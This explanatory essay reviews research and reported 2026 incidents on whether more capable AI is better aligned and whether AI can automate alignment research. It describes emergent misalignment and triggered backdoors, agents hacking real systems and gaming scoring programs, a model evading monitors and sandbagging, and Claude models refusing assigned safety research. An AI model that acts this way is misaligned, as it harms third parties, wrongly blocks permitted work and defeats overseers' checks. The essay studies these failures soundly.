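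His review of earlier studies found no consistent trend. As one family of models that accept images grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, failures from relying on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, but "visual sycophancy", or eagerness to please, rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

All of these comparisons count how often models go wrong. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether their mistakes are consistent. A system that pursues the wrong goal should make similar mistakes each time, while a confused one's mistakes should vary.

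They use the standard division of error into two parts:

error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance.

Suppose you put a 100-gram weight on some kitchen scales. If they always show 110 grams, the bias is 10 and the variance is 0. If they show 90 half the time and 110 the other half, the average is right, so the bias is 0 and the variance is 100. The average squared error is 100 in both cases. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

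The researchers tested models on science exams, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually running each question at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more its errors came from variance. Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

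A model can make fewer mistakes while becoming less consistent, in the sense that a larger share of its error comes from variance. If bias<sup>2</sup> falls from 100 to 25 and variance from 100 to 50, total error drops from 200 to 75, but variance's share rises from half to two thirds. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like a system steadily pursuing a bad goal.

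This is some comfort to anyone worried about a brilliant paperclip maker, but it applies less well to the failures that worry people most. The measured tasks mostly had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe none had a badly chosen reward. When the reward is wrong, they expect capable models to become consistently wrong in the way the reward encourages. GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating on METR's coding tasks may be an example. Variance can also do harm, for example if an agent accidentally deletes a company's records one time in a thousand.

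### The same model after different training

Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of capability, because the models also differ in their data and training. A cleaner experiment starts with one model and changes only its behavior.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on 6,000 requests for help with code. Each answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

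In one control, a copy of GPT-4o trained on secure code stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause the misalignment. Another control kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a computer security class, and that copy also gave almost no misaligned answers. The security-class copy and the misaligned copy both started as GPT-4o and learned to write the same flawed code, so GPT-4o's capability can't explain the difference in their behaviour. The difference seems to come from what the examples implied about the assistant, since it is malicious to hide a flaw from someone who trusts you but not to show one to a student.

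Betley and colleagues could also make the change depend on a trigger. The model then behaved normally in ordinary tests but gave misaligned answers when the trigger appeared.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is broad but uneven, with the model behaving much worse on some questions than others. The model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions these would be. The researchers also varied the learning schedule to look for a version that learned the narrow task equally well without becoming misaligned elsewhere, but they found no strong example.

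These results refute the idea that a capable model is aligned because it is capable. GPT-4o had learned that enslaving people is wrong, and further training on code is unlikely to have erased this. But the results also give some support to alignment by default. If a few thousand examples of one kind of bad behaviour can produce many other kinds, the model must represent them as related, and developers may be able to use the same connection to produce widespread good behaviour from a small number of examples.

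### What frontier systems did in 2026

The most capable systems also had some of the most serious failures of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, so this looks like reward hacking on a much larger scale than cheating on a coding task.

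The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem that month. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in one of its tests took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI says its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took two of them.

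UK AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters to see what they could do. The software developer Simon Willison thought this made the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". The set-up explains how the agents could reach those targets, but not why they attacked them, since their instructions identified the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. They may have mistaken the outside systems for part of the exercise, which would be a failure of understanding rather than of goals.

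In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off for this test too.

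These figures count *completed* attacks, so they depend on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. Astra completed attacks 4.6 times as often as Sol. If both models tried equally often, Astra would have to be 4.6 times as likely to succeed when it tried. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement are too mixed to show whether that is plausible. On one hacking test, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time and Sol 30.3%, a ratio of 1.4. On another, which used recently discovered flaws, Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time and Sol 5.5%, a ratio of about seven. Astra could therefore have been more inclined to attack than Sol, or less inclined but much better at it.

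The distinction makes little difference to the people who own the targets, but it matters to developers because the two causes call for different remedies. If Astra is more inclined to attack, OpenAI needs to change how it trains the model. If Astra is only more able, every future model could do more damage even with the same inclinations, unless OpenAI improves those inclinations.

### Evidence of improvement

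OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model, and its own tests support that. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour across more than 54,000 coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the totals as 34 for Astra (about one in 1,600 tasks) and 73 for Sol (about one in 740). But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

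OpenAI also compared Astra with Anthropic's models on computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The table sets those results beside each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability, also from OpenAI's announcement:

| Model | Capability index | Safety failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 11.5% |
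| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 18.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 22.0% |

Among Anthropic's three models, the more capable ones failed less often. Across all five models, the rank correlation between capability and safety is +0.4, but five is far too few to learn much from, as Wang and colleagues' experience with seven models shows. The comparison between Astra and Sol is more informative. They score almost the same on this index, but Sol failed nine times as often. However, Astra is well ahead on many other tests.

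A score of 0% in OpenAI's tests doesn't mean that the model never misbehaves. A model that goes out of bounds 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of staying in bounds for 100 independent runs. A model might also behave better because it can tell that it is being tested. Six days after publishing its system card, OpenAI updated it to say more about these limits, including that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. UK AISI's simulations were one such setting.

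Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than Sol's. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test undetected. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from telling the model to hide, and that Astra breaks fewer restrictions overall. Still, a model's control over its own reasoning is a capability, and here more of it makes alignment harder to check.

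Outside testers have found good behaviour too. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed sabotage. However, two Claude models often refused to do the research, citing concerns such as its direction or their own involvement in training AI. Open refusal is much less worrying than sabotage, but a company that wanted the research done wouldn't consider it aligned behaviour.

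Even if Astra is better aligned than Sol, its greater capability may not be the reason. OpenAI says it made changes aimed at alignment throughout training, from Astra's initial training data to the way it graded the model's later work. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to train a more capable model without any new alignment work and see how it behaved, and no company is likely to release such a model.

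Alignment work doesn't guarantee improvement from one model to the next either. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped its plan for an October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the new model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

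## Could an AGI solve alignment for us?

A system that isn't reliably aligned could still be good at alignment research, and people could then use its work to align it or its successors. In 2022, OpenAI adopted a plan of this kind, which was to build a system aligned well enough to help people solve the rest of the alignment problem (*Our approach to alignment research*, 2022).

### The case for handing over the research

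Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, called such a system a "minimal viable product" for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that customers can use. He argued that it wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human researchers, because it could work faster and try many more ideas. It wouldn't have to be perfectly aligned either. An assistant that suggests experiments doesn't need access to the open internet, and its suggestions can be useful even if it doesn't tell people everything it knows.

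In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets as the goal AI that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He thinks people should aim for this even if they could align a superintelligence by themselves, because a safe research assistant should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence and would probably help them finish sooner. People who couldn't build a safe superintelligence by themselves might still be able to build the assistant.

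His other reason is that alignment will probably fall behind if AI systems do most of the work of making AI more capable while alignment still depends on a small number of slow humans.

The plan to have an AGI solve alignment relies on people recognising good research that they couldn't have produced. This is often possible, just as a workable exam timetable is hard to devise but easy to check. Leike asked what the best idea would look like if a future model produced a million ideas for alignment.

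Suppose that one in every 1,000 of those ideas is good, and that a reviewer accepts 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. Of the million ideas, 1,000 are good. The reviewer accepts 900 of them, along with 9,990 bad ones, so only about 8% of the accepted ideas are good. Asking the system for more ideas doesn't change that percentage. To raise it to 90%, the reviewer would have to accept only about one in 10,000 bad ideas.

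### Checking a vision system and checking alignment

A foundry can check a crack detector without understanding how it works, by testing it on new X-rays of castings that the foundry has cut open. If the detector finds 950 of 1,000 cracks, it will probably do about as well on similar castings.

A vision task can be easy to check even without a written rule for the right answer. Nobody can define exactly which arrangements of pixels show a bus, but almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, use this example to distinguish tasks that are only "fuzzy" from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They argue that alignment research contains many tasks of the second kind. For instance, researchers may train a small model to deceive people and then find a way to detect its lies.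 Somebody then has to judge how well that result applies to a far more capable model that learned to deceive without anyone intending it.

The most important failures may also never appear in tests. Suppose a model would misuse its access only if it were running a company's computers with nobody watching. Its developers can't safely give it that access to find out, so they use substitutes such as simulations and honesty tests. Even after a million test conversations without a failure, they would have learned very little about how the model behaves when it is running the computers.

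A vision test can leave out important cases too, for example if all the X-rays come from one old machine. But the foundry will find out when cracked castings reach customers, and it can retrain the detector. Science often corrects itself similarly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues worry that alignment researchers won't get the chance to correct their mistakes, because the first failure of a powerful enough system could be impossible to undo.

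This contrast applies mainly to catastrophic failures. If a chatbot flatters its users, its developers can measure the problem, release a better version and measure again. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people have a good record of judging ideas by experiments and proofs. He is less hopeful about automating "conceptual" research, such as predicting how a superintelligence would behave, which people can judge mainly by thinking about it. He suggests automating the experimental work first, then using it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work.

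### When the supervisor is weaker than the student

An AGI might produce work that no human could judge directly. Nobody had such a system to experiment on, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the AGI.

They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it sometimes got wrong. They then trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect supervisor. Their measure is the "performance gap recovered":

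PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student gets 72%, and the copy with perfect supervision gets 80%, then

PGR = (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6.

A student that copied all its supervisor's mistakes would score 0.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, even though the training rewarded copying them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already represents many of the relevant tasks, so the labels only have to bring out what it has learned. Alignment by default relies on much the same hope.

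On ordinary language tasks, a version of GPT-4 supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, typically recovered about half the performance gap. When Burns and colleagues changed the training to reward the stronger model for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, it recovered nearly 80%.

The students did much worse on the task closest to alignment training, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where they usually recovered only about 10%. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student often improved early in training and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's errors.

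Supervising a superhuman system could be harder still. GPT-4 was trained on a lot of text by people who were good at these tasks, but nobody has written superhuman answers to train a model on. Human mistakes might also be easier for a superhuman model to imitate than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4, because the superhuman model would have learned a lot about how people judge things.

Later work gives some reason to worry about a large gap in ability. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that on an image-recognition version of the test, the PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got further behind the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's error and traces them mainly to the supervisor's quality and what the training rewards. But on Burns and colleagues' language tasks, larger students recovered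 more of the performance gap.

### AI researchers with a score to improve

By 2026, AI agents were doing research on this problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find training methods that would raise the PGR for two small open models. The task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

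The agents' methods didn't always work in new settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and the second-best made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, they found no improvement beyond random noise. They tried only one method and used a simple way of scoring answers, so the result may reflect the trial's limits more than the agents'.

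The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. The scoring program was supposed to keep the test answers secret and report only an overall score. Some agents worked out the correct answer to a question by changing only their answer to that question and checking whether the score went up. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries they found.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment closer to everyday alignment work, in which agents tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, trained a small model for about half an hour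 and received a score. It could then look at what the other agents had tried and start again.

The score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closes, so raising a model from 60% to 80% on a safety test scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests for each failure using the geometric mean, so a method that scored 0 on any of them got 0 overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and didn't let the agents copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

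The agents reduced all ten failures. For each failure, their top method also beat the untrained model on a test no agent had seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn to pass particular tests.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

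However, Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison. The agents could see their results and try again, while the people couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scores for each failure, so some of it is luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The human researchers may also not have been the strongest in the field. The study is stronger evidence that agents can test many ideas cheaply than that their ideas are better than people's.

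A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery". A few agents tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from confirmed cheating, but they note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

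### AI researchers without one

Much research doesn't begin with a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer matches the kind it was built for.

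Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading AI conference.

The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. But the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

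The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Those reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, which is some evidence that checking is easier than producing. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. The agents needed to redesign their experiments, but they mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats.

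Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems, so the result doesn't seem specific to one model or set of tools. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

Leike predicted in a 2023 podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that ordinary progress in machine learning would automate designing and running experiments. He expected that alignment researchers would have to work specifically on automating decisions about what to do next, from choosing a research direction to choosing which program to run. His prediction broadly fits Claude Opus 4.8, which was good at improving a score but poor at making those decisions.

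### The problem of order

Vision research can wait for AGI. If nobody improves crack detection before then, a foundry can keep paying human inspectors. Once an AGI builds a detector, the foundry can test it and reject it if it misses too many cracks.

People would need a solution to alignment to know whether to trust the AGI that provided it. Asking an AGI to solve alignment is a bit like asking an accountant suspected of fraud to audit his own books. He might do an honest job, but any reason to doubt him is also a reason to doubt the audit.

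Carlsmith discusses AIs that deliberately undermine alignment research in order to gain power. Such a system might put mistakes into its work, or do worse work than it could, which researchers call "sandbagging". Sandbagging would be especially hard to notice, because reviewers can find a mistake by checking the work but don't know what a better idea would have looked like.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that serious errors could go undetected even if the system has no hidden aims. Suppose its first drafts contain 90 errors that human reviewers notice and ten that they don't. Training it to satisfy the reviewers may remove the 90 and leave the ten, and the reviewers would then find nothing wrong. This is another case of a system optimising a proxy, in this case the reviewers' approval, instead of correctness.

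Researchers can also make mistakes when they combine results that are individually sound. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the probability that all ten are misleading is one in ten. Copies of one AI system share their training and probably many of their blind spots, so a thousand studies from them could be much weaker evidence than they appear.

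Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also share assumptions and miss errors. They give reasons to expect the AI's errors to be harder to find, but they don't measure how much harder. That would be worth knowing before ruling the plan out, because the alternative is to rely on much less research, done by humans, with some of the same faults.

### Whether weaker systems are enough

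AI systems may be able to give useful help before AGI arrives. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study reduced ten real failures, though few people would call those agents AGIs. A system that can't plan well over several days is less able to carry out a long deception, so people have less reason to fear that it's sabotaging the work. If such systems could do most of the research before AGI arrived, the problem of order would be much smaller.

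The objection is that the most useful alignment research may require general intelligence. To judge whether a stronger system will stay honest in unfamiliar situations, a researcher has to understand machine learning, what people want and how a clever system might fool people. An AI that understood all this would have much of what it needed to do so. People would therefore need to know whether they could trust it by the time it could help with the hardest questions.

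Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from people could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts, partly because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for its own purposes. He infers that somebody will probably have AI capable of this research for at least some time before a loss of control.

This is only partly reassuring. If every dangerous AI can do the research, the ability to do it arrives no later than the danger. The plan would be much safer if the ability arrived well before the danger, but Carlsmith's inference doesn't show whether the interval would be several years or a few weeks.

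The disagreement depends largely on whether good research judgement can be separated from the other abilities that make a system dangerous. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had the engineering skill but lacked the judgement. The objection is serious if that judgement improves only as systems become more capable in general, but much weaker if developers can train it in a system with limited abilities elsewhere.

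Weaker systems could be useful even then. Carlsmith points out that they might produce evidence that alignment is too hard to solve in the time available, which could help persuade people to slow down.

### Small steps and successive generations

Another reply to the problem of order is that people can divide the system's long arguments into small claims and check each one, with other AI systems pointing out possible mistakes. In a method called debate, two AIs argue opposite sides, and a human judges the step on which they disagree. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising work that is too hard to judge directly.

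Dividing the work makes many problems easier, but small errors add up. If an argument has 200 steps and a checker judges each one correctly 99.5% of the time, the chance of judging every step correctly is 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or about 37%. Several independent checkers could do much better.

Bowkis and colleagues worry most that some of the small steps will still require difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Someone also has to combine the answers, which is hard when many depend on the same assumption. Carlsmith is unsure how far such methods can go, and finds it hard to imagine them enabling average online gig workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

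People could also build trust from one generation of AI to the next. Humans would check a fairly weak system thoroughly and use it to help align a slightly stronger one, which would then help align its successor. No generation would have to supervise one much more capable than itself.

Burns and colleagues tried a simple version of this by training a series of models, each on labels from the next smaller one. On chess puzzles, this worked better than training a large model directly on labels from a much smaller one, especially for the largest models. It helped only slightly on language tasks, and not at all in predicting which answers people prefer.

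Chen and colleagues tested one step of such a chain with more advanced models. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable by one general measure. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. That is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the same ten failures.

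Each step in a long chain has to be very reliable. If every generation has a 98% chance of aligning the next, the chance of getting through ten generations without a failure is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%. People might catch a failure and go back a step, but if they miss it, a misaligned system will help decide whether its successor is safe. The plan also depends on people judging the first system correctly, since every later judgement relies partly on that one.

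There may not be time to test alignment methods carefully. Chen and colleagues' agents could test an idea in half an hour, but some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them. Improvements in capability are often quicker to measure, so each new generation of AI could be ready before anyone has finished testing the methods for aligning it.

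### The work that would remain

Even if AI systems ran most of the experiments, somebody would have to choose what to fix. Chen and colleagues' agents had a score to improve because people had already identified the ten failures and built tests for them. If a failure is new or very rare, there may be no test for it. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation will have, using the histories of earlier ones. That might help, though the model would have few past examples of the worst failures to learn from.

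People would also have to build tests the agents couldn't exploit. Wen and colleagues expect this to become the main limit on progress, since agents can now produce and try ideas so easily. The work includes ordinary security, such as keeping the answers on a computer the agents can't reach, and finding problems whose answers people already know. Bowkis and colleagues propose using research projects that were completed after a model's training data ends. The model can't have read the results, so researchers can see whether it reaches the right conclusions and whether reviewers notice when it doesn't.

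Companies would also have to pay for the work and wait for it. Carlsmith considers lack of time, computing power and staff a serious way that using AI to solve alignment could fail, even with excellent AI researchers. An AGI could design a six-month safety trial, but its developers would still have to delay the product until the trial ended.

Finally, somebody has to decide whose wishes the system should follow. One of Chen and colleagues' ten failures is revealing personal information when the model shouldn't, and people disagree about when that is. Suppose a family shares an AI assistant, and a mother asks it what her 15-year-old son has been telling it. She may think she has a right to know, the son may think the conversations are private, and the company may want to avoid complaints from either. An AGI could predict what each of them would say and how each possible rule would work out.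 It could also train the assistant to follow any of those rules, but someone would still have to choose one.
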